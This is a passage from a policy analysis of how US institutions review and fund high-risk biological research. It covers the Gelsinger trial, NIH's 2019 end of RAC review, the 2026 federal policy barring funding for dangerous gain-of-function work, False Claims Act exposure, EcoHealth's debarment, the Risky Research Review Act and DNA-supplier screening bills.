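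The trial had gone through extensive review. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a panel of outside experts that discussed gene-transfer trials in public, considered the trial in 1995. Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in *The Biotech Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (The New York Times Magazine, November 1999) that two of the panel's scientific reviewers had thought the experiment too dangerous for people with mild disease. The panel approved the trial after the researchers agreed to infuse the virus into the bloodstream away from the liver. FDA later had them go back to directing the infusion at the liver, and nobody told the panel.

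In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve individual gene-transfer trials. Researchers still had to submit their plans, and the RAC could discuss new or troubling ones. But by the time Gelsinger enrolled, only FDA could issue a federal order stopping the trial, while NIH could only threaten the university's grants.

FDA inspectors concluded that the team had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers, which should have paused the trial. They also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level on the day before the infusion was above the trial's limit, and that the consent form did not mention the deaths of monkeys given a related virus. The university and the researchers disputed some of the findings. If FDA was right, the failure came mostly after approval, when the bodies that could have stopped the trial lacked the information they needed to do so.

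| Action after the death | Date | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| FDA stops all the institute's gene-transfer trials | January 2000 | FDA law |
| NIH requires its panel's initial review to finish before an IBC gives final approval | October 2000 | Terms of NIH funding |
| FDA begins proceedings to disqualify the institute's director, James Wilson | November 2000 | FDA law |
| NIH revises its rules on reporting harm to match FDA's more closely | November 2001 | Terms of NIH funding |
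| Two research institutions and three investigators settle with the government | February 2005 | A statute on false claims for federal money, and FDA law |

The trial stopped after Gelsinger's death. About four months later, after inspecting the institute's records, FDA extended the halt to the institute's other trials. The hold protected people in those trials and did not depend on who funded them. In May 2000 the university announced that the institute would stop running human trials.

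NIH first responded by asking researchers using the same family of viruses for their records. It learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which the researchers had reported to NIH as required. Many of the events may have had nothing to do with the treatments, but the figure is still strong evidence that researchers were neglecting a condition of NIH funding and that NIH had not been checking. NIH took 13 months to make its first change to the Guidelines and 26 months to revise the reporting rules.

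The Justice Department alleged that the researchers had made false statements to NIH, FDA and the IRBs. The 2005 settlement resolved claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain federal funds dishonestly. The University of Pennsylvania paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where another of the investigators worked, paid $514,622. Neither institution admitted wrongdoing. Wilson accepted limits on leading human trials for five years, and the two other investigators accepted restrictions for three.

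The settlement complicates the contrast between funding conditions and statutes. Breaking a grant condition ordinarily puts future money at risk, but lying about compliance to get or keep a grant can bring a lawsuit under a law that provides for triple damages. If a private company had run the same trial without federal money, the government could not have brought this kind of grant claim. FDA would still have had the power to put the trial on clinical hold and disqualify investigators.

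### The end of NIH's separate review

NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-transfer trials in 2019. Before that, a trial under the NIH Guidelines could enrol participants only after its investigators had registered it with NIH and obtained approval from the local IBC, the IRB and any relevant regulator, according to NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018). Researchers then had to send safety reports to both NIH and FDA. No other area of clinical research had this double system.

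NIH argued that the field had matured and that other bodies now did the same work. FDA had approved gene therapies for sale, and the public database ClinicalTrials.gov listed trials. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had recommended that the RAC review only exceptional trials, and very few had qualified since.

NIH received 43 comments on its proposal (NIH, 2019). Many supported reducing duplication, but some people in research ethics and oversight argued that neither FDA nor the IRBs could replace a public discussion, especially with new gene-editing methods arriving. One suggested that RAC members might have chosen to review more trials if NIH had given them the chance. Others warned that some IBCs lacked the expertise to judge a clinical trial and relied on the RAC's discussions. A few wanted IBCs to still be able to request a review, particularly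 for trials in children.

NIH replied that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of this field. It added that IBCs had always been responsible for the biosafety of these trials, and that claiming they could not manage without the RAC undermined their authority. NIH turned the RAC into a general advisory committee on emerging biotechnology and stopped updating its detailed database of gene-transfer trials. IBCs no longer had to review consent forms, leaving them to IRBs and FDA alone. The changes took effect on the day NIH published them, about eight months after it proposed them.

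This removed a source of public scrutiny but not a veto, because NIH had lost the power to refuse individual trials in 1997. The public still lost information, because FDA normally keeps applications for unapproved drugs confidential and ClinicalTrials.gov lacks the technical detail that NIH's database held. Trials still need an IRB's approval and FDA's permission, plus the local IBC's approval if the Guidelines cover the institution. NIH could drop its own review through a notice because the requirement was a term of its grants, but it had no power to relax FDA's requirements.

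### How often committees refuse

Outright refusals seem to be rare. In 1978 Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum reported in *Science* that review boards at 61 American institutions asked for changes or more information in roughly half of the proposals and rejected very few. The study is old, and nobody keeps a national count of refusals, but people who work with IRBs and animal committees generally describe the same pattern.

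Critics take this as evidence that the committees approve whatever their colleagues propose. Lawrence Hansen and co-authors (2012), two of whom worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, found that animal researchers made up, on average, about two-thirds of the members of animal committees at the leading research universities they examined. These members know the methods, but they may also sympathise with a colleague whose project resembles their own.

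Committee members reply that they usually act by requiring changes. The federal regulations on animal research favour this, because a committee can assign a proposal to a single reviewer, who may approve it, require modifications or send it to the full committee, but may not refuse it. A PI who receives a long list of objections may redesign the experiment or give up, and neither outcome counts as a refusal. A university may also discourage a doubtful project before anyone submits it.

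This is a fair reply, but it needs evidence about the changes. Adding a painkiller or lowering a dose alters an experiment, while rewriting a consent form may leave it just as risky. To test whether committees judge consistently, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog took 150 proposals that 50 animal committees had recently reviewed and had a second committee review each one without knowing the first decision. Their 2001 study in *Science* found that the two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. The decision on a project may therefore depend heavily on which committee reviews it, so a low refusal rate is hard to interpret as a sign of either lenient committees or good proposals.

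In a 2009 investigation, GAO invented a company and a surgical gel, wrote a deliberately unsafe plan for testing the gel on people, and sent it to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it. The third, Coast IRB, approved it and later agreed, under pressure from FDA, to stop approving new studies. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often IRBs approve unsafe studies, but the result shows that some boards do refuse them and that a sponsor rejected by one board might still get approval from another.

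Comparable figures for IBCs are scarce, although researchers could now count refusals, deferrals and required changes in the minutes that NIH-funded institutions must post. The count would miss projects that a biosafety officer talked a scientist out of before the meeting, and decisions at private companies whose committees do not have to publish anything.

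## The 2026 federal policy on high-risk life sciences research

IBCs, IRBs and animal committees lack clear grounds to refuse a well-contained experiment on the basis that its product or results would be dangerous. The federal government addressed that gap in a policy dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It also creates a national panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), to examine borderline projects. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research.

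However, the prohibition applies to the funding, so a laboratory that pays for its own DGOF research does not break the law by ignoring the policy. The policy carries penalties well beyond those in the NIH Guidelines, so it is a good test of how close a funding condition can come to a ban.

### From the 2025 order to the 2026 policy

Earlier administrations had also tried to control this research through grants. The Obama administration paused funding in 2014 for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (Reason, 2025). The first Trump administration let such funding resume in 2017, provided that a health department panel vetted the riskiest experiments. In 2024, the Biden administration tried to clarify which experiments needed that vetting with a new policy. Critics complained throughout that the most dangerous work continued.

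Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, required agencies to end funding for DGOF research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Three days later, Schor (2025) told NIH's own scientists in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research* that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy. No replacement was in place yet, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the policies that the 2024 policy was meant to replace still applied.

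While the new policy was pending, NIH restricted research through grant notices. On 7 May it stopped accepting applications for DGOF research, and in June it began ending or suspending its support for existing projects, including collaborations that received no NIH money. The White House science office finished the policy more than ten months after its 120-day deadline.

### What counts as dangerous

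The ban covers research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
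- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This second requirement narrows the policy, because ordinary research often produces one of the seven outcomes to some degree. For example, scientists adapt viruses to infect mice to test vaccines, which changes the viruses' host range. A genetic change might also make the bacterium in the opening example more stable, but that bacterium rarely causes serious disease, so a reviewer would struggle to describe a societal disaster that could follow.

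A separate class, potential DGOF research, covers work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. An agency can fund this work after the ITPRB reviews it. The policy also prohibits federally funded life sciences research involving countries or entities of concern. This category depends on their location and affiliations, not on the seven outcomes.

In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, the lawyer Baer (2026) points out that the boundary between prohibited and potential DGOF research is hard to locate. The ban requires a "substantial risk" of an outcome. The standard for potential DGOF research is looser, requiring only that relevant experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". If experts put the chance at 10%, an agency could plausibly place the project in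 either class.

Under a footnote that makes the ban even less absolute, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against the harm it could cause. Two reviewers could therefore agree about the risk of a vaccine experiment but disagree about whether it is DGOF research because they value the vaccine differently.

The American Society for Microbiology argues that these broad categories could stop research the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious-disease specialists. The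 Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce catastrophic risks, had welcomed parts of the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but thought the order threatened research that protects people from biological threats.

The government defends the policy on the grounds that risk does not follow a list of microbes. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" to replace several complex and subjective ones. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, supports the case-by-case review of borderline work because, he argues, no number of lists could anticipate everything biologists might do.

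FSAP's record supports him on this point. FSAP took nearly two years to restrict combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, and it had excluded the weakened plague strain that killed Malcolm Casadaban. A definition based on outcomes would have covered dangerous coronavirus combinations as soon as someone proposed one.

But the new standard does not seem clear. A scientist can look up whether a microbe is a select agent, but even an honest applicant may not know whether a project is DGOF research until federal officials decide. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define objective criteria for applying the definition and make their decisions transparent. That would keep the broad coverage and make decisions easier to predict, though precise criteria could also help someone design an experiment that falls outside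 them.

### How a proposal reaches the national panel

A PI applying for federal life sciences funding must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and confirm the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application. If the PI thinks the project may qualify, a second local committee becomes involved before the application goes to the agency.

The policy calls this committee an institutional review entity (IRE). It has at least five members with enough knowledge of the life sciences to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions to draw members from their IBC and the local community. The IRE and the PI first prepare a short analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks,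 which the agency sends to the ITPRB.

The PI helps write the assessment at both stages. The PI knows the experiment best but also has an interest in getting it funded. The IRE can record its concerns, but the policy does not expressly let it reject a proposal. The policy also has no rule like the one that bars administrators from approving work that an IRB or animal committee has refused. An institution could still choose not to submit a project that its IRE had concerns about.

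The ITPRB should finish its review within 90 days, where practicable. Agency leaders can request a review of no more than 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds directly to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. If the agency funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the PI is following the plan. A PI whose work may have become DGOF research must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

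Under the policy's definition, the plan must ensure that nobody carries out DGOF research, and it is also "not a plan on how to allow for" potential DGOF research. Taken literally, the second part would require the plan to remove the feature that sent the project to the ITPRB. The agencies probably do not intend this, since the policy allows funding for potential DGOF research after review, but they will have to explain how the definition fits with that permission.

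Most projects will never reach the ITPRB, because their PIs will report that they don't meet either definition. Funding agencies must look for mistakes in the proposals they are considering, and the ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. These audits could be a serious check on self-reporting, but the policy sets no minimum, so the ITPRB could audit none.

### Whether the ITPRB has a veto

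The ITPRB gives the funding agency a "final recommendation" to inform its decision, which the policy does not require the agency to follow. A potential DGOF project becomes eligible for funding "following review and recommendation" by the panel, so the panel must make its recommendation first, but the wording does not clearly require a favourable one.

An agency would still find an unfavourable opinion hard to ignore. If the ITPRB concluded that a project was DGOF research, the agency would have to reach the opposite conclusion to fund it lawfully under the policy. The panel must report publicly on its recommendations every year, and White House offices can audit the agencies' records. Most agency heads will probably accept an unfavourable opinion, but they keep the final decision.

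This is a particular problem when an agency proposes its own research. The policy covers scientists at federal laboratories, so NIH could employ the PI, fund the experiment and decide what to do with the panel's advice. The funding agencies also set up the ITPRB, and its members include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the body's structure does not guarantee as much independence as the term "independent third-party" implies.

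The ITPRB is due to write its own charter and procedures, which could strengthen its position if the agencies agreed to treat an adverse finding as final. Until then, the ITPRB advises, and the funding agency can refuse funding. A university cannot overrule that refusal, but it can look for private money, and so can a company. Neither the ITPRB nor the agency can use this policy to stop a privately funded experiment from starting, so neither has a veto in the sense used here.

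### Revocation, ineligibility and the employer

The policy's sanctions matter to anyone who has or wants federal funding. An agency can immediately revoke funding and make the violator ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years. It can also treat a scientist's violation as a violation by their employer. These terms are due to appear in every life sciences grant and contract.

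For a university with $300 million a year in federal life sciences funding, five years of ineligibility could cost $1.5 billion. A research vice-president would therefore have a strong reason to stop a doubtful project, even if the PI was willing to risk it. The clause on employers gives colleagues and managers a reason to pay attention to a scientist's work, which a penalty on the individual might not do.

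The severity of these penalties also makes them hard to use. An agency that excluded an entire university for five years would end many projects unrelated to the violation, including research the agency considers important. Even at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, the health department soon let much of the work resume. The policy permits these penalties but doesn't require them, so agencies will probably use smaller ones in most cases.

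An honest mistake can also lead to sanctions, because the policy lists "failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" as a possible reason to revoke funding, alongside deliberate false statements. Since the definition of DGOF research is unclear, a cautious PI may send harmless projects for review or avoid the field altogether. But the agencies can impose penalties only as existing law allows, and federal rules generally give an organisation a chance to contest exclusion from funding.

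### The False Claims Act

The policy also makes it easier for the government to sue recipients. Every award must include a clause in which the recipient confirms that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which the government invoked after Jesse Gelsinger's death. The Act applies when someone knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that is material to one. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who knows about the fraud can start the lawsuit and keep a share of the recovery.

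Suppose a university receives a $2 million grant after falsely certifying that a project involves no DGOF research, and draws the money through ten payment requests. If a court treats the whole grant as the government's loss, triple damages come to $6 million. Penalties for the ten claims, at 2025 rates of about $14,000 to $29,000 each, add between $140,000 and $290,000. If the government joined a case brought by a laboratory technician, the technician would normally receive 15% to 25% of the total, or roughly $0.9 million to $1.6 million.

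The university might argue that only $200,000 went to the prohibited experiment. If the court accepted that figure as the government's loss, damages and penalties would fall to between $740,000 and $890,000. Courts do not always accept such arguments in grant cases. In *Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a federal appeals court allowed triple damages on all the grant money paid after false statements about an NIH training programme, because the government had not received the kind of training it had agreed to fund.

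Universities have paid far more than the amount in this example. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to obtain and keep federal grants.

The new clause improves the government's position, but it may not settle whether a particular lie was material. The Supreme Court considered this question in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a case about a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Some of the staff who treated her lacked the required qualifications or supervision, but the clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for their services. The Court ruled that a clinic could be liable for hiding such failures, but that the government could not make a requirement material just by calling it material. If the government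 regularly pays recipients it knows are breaking a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule does not matter to payment.

A false answer about DGOF research would probably pass this test, because the policy's main purpose is to keep federal money away from such work. The case against a university that failed to keep records of its annual training would be much weaker, even though the clause covers the entire policy. The agencies could also weaken future cases by continuing to pay after they discovered violations of the central ban.

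The government would also have to show that the defendant made the false statement knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. A PI who sincerely thought a project fell outside a vague definition might therefore have a defence, but one who thought it was probably DGOF research could not escape liability by having a lawyer come up with a reasonable alternative reading later.

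Many public universities are also protected from private whistleblower suits under the Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that a private whistleblower cannot use it to sue a state, and courts often treat state universities as part of the state. A technician at a private university could therefore bring a case that a technician in the same job at a state university could not.

### EcoHealth Alliance's exclusion from funding

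The government had imposed heavy funding sanctions in this field before the new policy. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, received an NIH grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses and their risk of infecting people. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for part of the work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) cites this collaboration as an example of the research the order was meant to prevent.

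Under a special condition NIH had placed on the grant, EcoHealth had to stop an experiment and tell NIH if an engineered virus grew much more strongly than expected. In October 2021 NIH informed Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with an engineered bat virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said the experiment had not met the definition of research that needed special federal review, and that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. EcoHealth denied breaking the reporting condition and blamed NIH's online system for part of the delay in filing an annual report that was almost two years late.

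NIH first tried to sanction EcoHealth by cancelling its grant in April 2020. A few months later, it reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it under new conditions. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general concluded that NIH had not followed proper procedures for the cancellation, and that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had adequately monitored the work in Wuhan. NIH restarted the grant in 2023 without the Wuhan institute.

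The health department then used a broader power, under rules that protect federal programmes from irresponsible recipients. It can suspend an organisation from new awards while it considers debarment, which excludes the organisation for a fixed period. It suspended EcoHealth on 14 May 2024, citing problems with monitoring and reporting, and suspended the organisation's president, Peter Daszak, a week later. In January 2025 it debarred both for five years, longer than the usual three years under federal guidance. The exclusion applied across the government, so EcoHealth could not seek funding from another agency instead.

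This was a severe punishment for an organisation that depended on federal grants, and it also applied to Daszak personally. But it came years after the disputed experiments, and the government had relied on EcoHealth to report what happened in a laboratory abroad. The Wuhan institute refused to hand over its laboratory notebooks. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but it had no power under American law to inspect the institute and could not stop China from paying for the same work.

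Under the July 2026 policy, EcoHealth would have had to seek a federal decision about its work before getting the money, and its contract would have stated the five-year penalty. The ban on funding research in countries of concern could have prevented the collaboration if the government had listed China. Debarment would still not prohibit an organisation from doing the experiments with private funds.

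### Research that the government does not fund

The White House acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research in the United States. The policy assigns an interagency group to consider further measures, including new regulations and laws. Jones Day (2026) also highlights this limit on the ban in a newsletter on life sciences policy.

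The treatment of private money depends on whether the institution receives any federal life sciences funding.

| Source of money | Duty to check for DGOF research | Effect on DGOF research |
|---|---|---|
| Federal award | PI, institution and agency must check | Agency may not fund it |
| Private money at an institution with federal life sciences funds | Institution must check, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research each year | Policy encourages the institution to stop it |
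| Private money at an institution with no federal funds | Policy encourages the institution to check | Policy encourages the institution to stop it |

The restrictions in the middle row are surprisingly weak. A university that breaks a reporting rule could lose its federal funding, but the policy does not expressly forbid it from doing a DGOF experiment with private money. Its annual report might reach the agency after the experiment is over. By comparison, the NIH Guidelines require an IBC's approval for privately funded genetic engineering at a covered university, and NIH's August 2026 draft would extend such review to more institutions.

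Under the July 2026 policy, Boston University would have to check whether work like its self-funded coronavirus study met either definition, and report it if it did. But only federally supported projects would need the ITPRB's review, so the same dispute over what counts as federal funding could arise again.

The private company in the opening example has no duty to do any of this. It is "strongly encouraged" to copy the policy's procedures, and not doing so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". That warning could influence a start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but a company that expects to rely on investors and ordinary customers could disregard it. FSAP, export controls and any state or local law would still apply to both companies.

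### How far a condition may extend

The government could try to go further than the rule in the middle row and make universities abandon all DGOF research as a condition of any federal grant, but the Supreme Court limited that kind of condition in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with sex workers and did not want to declare this. The Court struck down the requirement, by six votes to two, for the American groups that had sued. It held that Congress could decide which activities its money supported, but could not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the programme.

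The 2013 ruling is an imperfect precedent for DGOF research because it protected speech, whereas infecting a mouse or changing a virus is mainly physical conduct, even when the purpose is to learn something. The courts have not settled how much protection, if any, the First Amendment gives scientific experiments. A university would have a much stronger claim if the government told it not to publish or discuss results from privately funded work.

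The White House seems to have recognized limits on its authority in the 2025 order, which asked for reports on research without federal funding only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order also called for funding recipients to certify that they did not take part in or fund certain dangerous research. The July policy omits that certification from its list of terms for new awards, although it keeps the clauses on false claims and employers. The omission gives universities less to challenge, but it also means fewer restrictions on private projects.

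State universities could also invoke the limits on conditional spending. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid funding, which can exceed a tenth of a state's budget. Losing five years of research money would hurt a university badly, but that money would be a much smaller share of most states' budgets. A state university may have a better argument that, because the definition of DGOF research is vague, it never knowingly accepted a condition covering its project.

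Courts also require agencies to act within their powers and give reasons, and they applied these requirements when NIH cancelled grants that did not match the administration's priorities. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, and judges ordered some of the cuts reversed. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that NIH had acted arbitrarily when it cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects such as race and gender.

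The Supreme Court partly blocked that ruling in August. One five-to-four majority concluded that researchers seeking their grant money probably had to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. A different majority let stand the judge's decision against the guidance NIH had used to choose the grants. UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study* relays a Guardian report on a lawsuit by other researchers, in which 14 plaintiffs accuse NIH of censorship and viewpoint discrimination. The next hearing in that case was due in November 2026.

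A PI who loses a grant over DGOF research could therefore face two legal cases, one over the rule and one over the money. The Court of Federal Claims can award compensation, but it generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant, and the laboratory may have closed before the court rules. This gives an agency considerable practical power even if it has made a legal mistake. NIH would have a better case than in the 2025 disputes if it cited a specific grant term and a documented finding that the experiment violated that term.

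### Deadlines, continuing pauses and a change of president

The policy's requirements depend on several bodies and documents that did not exist when the White House released it.

| Task | Time allowed | Date, counted from 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies create the ITPRB | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies give institutions guidance | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Institutions create IREs | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

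Some summaries count from the release on 28 July, which would move each date back by eight days. The policy also sets inconsistent deadlines for guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue it to institutions, while another gives departments 180 days to issue guidance suited to their missions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) commits the agency to the 120-day deadline.

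It is unclear whether the agencies met the first two deadlines. In early September, NIH still listed potential DGOF research as paused pending its own requirements. The Jones Day newsletter, dated 17 November, describes the July policy without mentioning any agency guidance or a working ITPRB. This omission is weak evidence of a delay, because the newsletter covers many subjects and the item may have been written earlier.

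An agency that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the policy, but research that NIH flagged as potential DGOF stays suspended until the guidance and the review body are ready, as FASEB's *Washington Update* explains. If both had been ready on 17 November and the ITPRB had taken its full 90 days, a project paused in June 2025 could have waited about 20 months for a recommendation. A PI might abandon the project before anyone decided that it was too dangerous. In this respect, the pause has stopped federally funded work more firmly than the ITPRB's advice might.

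A later administration could also undo the arrangement by revoking the order and telling agencies to write different grant terms, although the terms in existing awards would remain until the agencies changed them. The 2026 policy replaces the 2024 one, which was due to replace policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. PolicySoup's *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* describes a House bill that would give the order the force of law.

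## Bills that would put experiment review on a statutory footing

Congress could protect a national review panel from the next president by establishing it in statute. The Risky Research Review Act, which has cleared a Senate committee, would create such a panel and make its refusals binding on funding agencies. Other bills would regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA, and a few scholars have proposed licensing laboratories and experiments directly. The proposals differ most in how they would treat laboratories that take no federal money.

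### The Life Sciences Research Security Board

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The president would appoint its nine members: five life scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director subject to Senate confirmation. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years.

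The board would decide whether federal agencies may fund any experiment that "may enhance the transmissibility or virulence" of a high-consequence pathogen, or any research on such pathogens with results or products that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. The bill names 15 pathogens or groups of them, including the SARS and MERS families, Ebola virus and the plague bacterium. It also covers some select agents and any microbe that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease. It would not cover the bacterium in the opening example.

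An applicant for life sciences funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the project is high-risk. The agency would check the answer and notify the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award, and the board could review a project even if the applicant and the agency had both said it was not high-risk. But the board could hire only 25 staff, and NIH alone makes thousands of new awards a year, so the board would rely heavily on applicants to answer honestly and on agencies to check their answers carefully.

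The board would have 120 days to vote on a high-risk project. It would weigh the expected benefits against the risks, including the risks of the information the project might produce, and consider whether a safer method could achieve the same benefits. It could therefore refuse a well-contained experiment because its results would be dangerous, which an IBC has no clear power to do. It would also set minimum containment and security requirements for the projects it approved.

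Under the bill, no agency could fund a high-risk project without the board's approval. The agency's head could ask for a meeting after a refusal, but the bill provides no appeal. It also forbids agency employees to influence the board's decisions about research their agency funds. In an emergency, an agency could fund a project temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days. By contrast, under the July 2026 policy, the ITPRB only makes recommendations.

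The bill would let the president remove board members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but that protection may not hold because the Supreme Court has become sceptical of such limits. In May 2025 the Court allowed the president to keep members of two independent labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

The bill's ban on funding high-risk research without approval would begin 180 days after enactment, but the section that lets the board approve projects, even in emergencies, would take effect only after 270 days. Read literally, the bill would block new funding for this research for three months.

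### A statutory veto over federal money

Congress would create the board by statute, but the board could veto only federal funding and could directly order only the heads of agencies to act. As with the ITPRB, a university could lawfully use private money to run an experiment the board had refused, and a company that never applied for federal funds would not deal with the board.

The bill's penalties are also tied to federal funding, and it sets none for running a high-risk experiment with private money. An agency would have to refer an applicant that knowingly gave a false answer for possible exclusion from federal funding, and the applicant could also face prosecution for perjury. Agency employees who knowingly neglected their checks would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance. If a funded project unexpectedly became high-risk, the researchers would have to pause it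 within 24 hours.

The board might still learn about some of these experiments, because an applicant that reported high-risk research, or active work with a select agent, would have to disclose the funding sources for all its active research. The bill lets the board ask further questions but gives it no power to stop the privately funded research.

The act would make a refusal harder to undo than it is under the July 2026 policy, because neither the funding agency nor a new president could set it aside by order. The act would not necessarily make funding rules stricter, because the July policy prohibits funding DGOF research and the board could approve some of it. An administration could still keep that prohibition, since the board's approval would allow an agency to fund a project but not require it to.

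Paul introduced an earlier version in July 2024, and the committee approved it 8–1, according to Biosafety Now's *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* Its supporters included Jay Bhattacharya, then a Stanford professor. He now leads NIH, one of the agencies that would lose the final say over their own grants. That version reached the full Senate only in December, weeks before the Congress ended.

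The current version did better in committee, passing 11–2 in July 2025 (Redfield and Moffit, 2026, *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*). The committee sent it to the Senate without amendment that September. In mid-2026, PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* page still listed it on the Senate calendar, and the House version, H.R. 1864, was still in committee. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

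### What became of the promised strategy for private research

The president's May 2025 order gave the White House science office 180 days to develop a strategy for high-risk research that receives no federal funding. The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that previous policies had not covered this research. The deadline passed on 1 November 2025. In February 2026, Redfield, a former CDC director, and Moffit, both of the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained about the delay.

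The July 2026 policy acknowledged that a statute was needed and left the next steps to an interagency group. In September, two House committee chairs asked the Department of Energy, NIH and the National Science Foundation what further legal powers they needed for biosecurity, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). The order has led to some preparation for legislation, but no binding rule for companies that pay for their own experiments.

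### Regulating the DNA supplier

Many laboratories that engineer organisms buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, so a statute that regulated the suppliers would also affect customers who have never had a grant.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would give the Department of Commerce a year to write regulations for companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, in the United States.

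A supplier would have to check each order against a government list of worrying sequences and verify that the customer was genuine. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious orders, so that someone could not split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and buy each from a different company. Auditors would test suppliers at random, for example by posing as customers with suspicious orders. The attorney general could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organisation.

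This system would screen materials and buyers, not experiments. If the company in the opening example ordered its altered gene, the supplier would probably find no match on the list, confirm that the company existed and ship the DNA. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers now investigate the intended use when an order contains a worrying sequence. But that investigation is a check for misuse. A respected scientist with a legitimate reason to handle the sequence could pass it and still plan an experiment that an IBC would consider reckless.

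Screening also misses dangerous changes that need no purchased DNA, such as those that arise when scientists repeatedly grow a microbe under selected conditions. Screening is better suited to stopping an impostor from obtaining the parts of a virus than to reviewing a professional's research.

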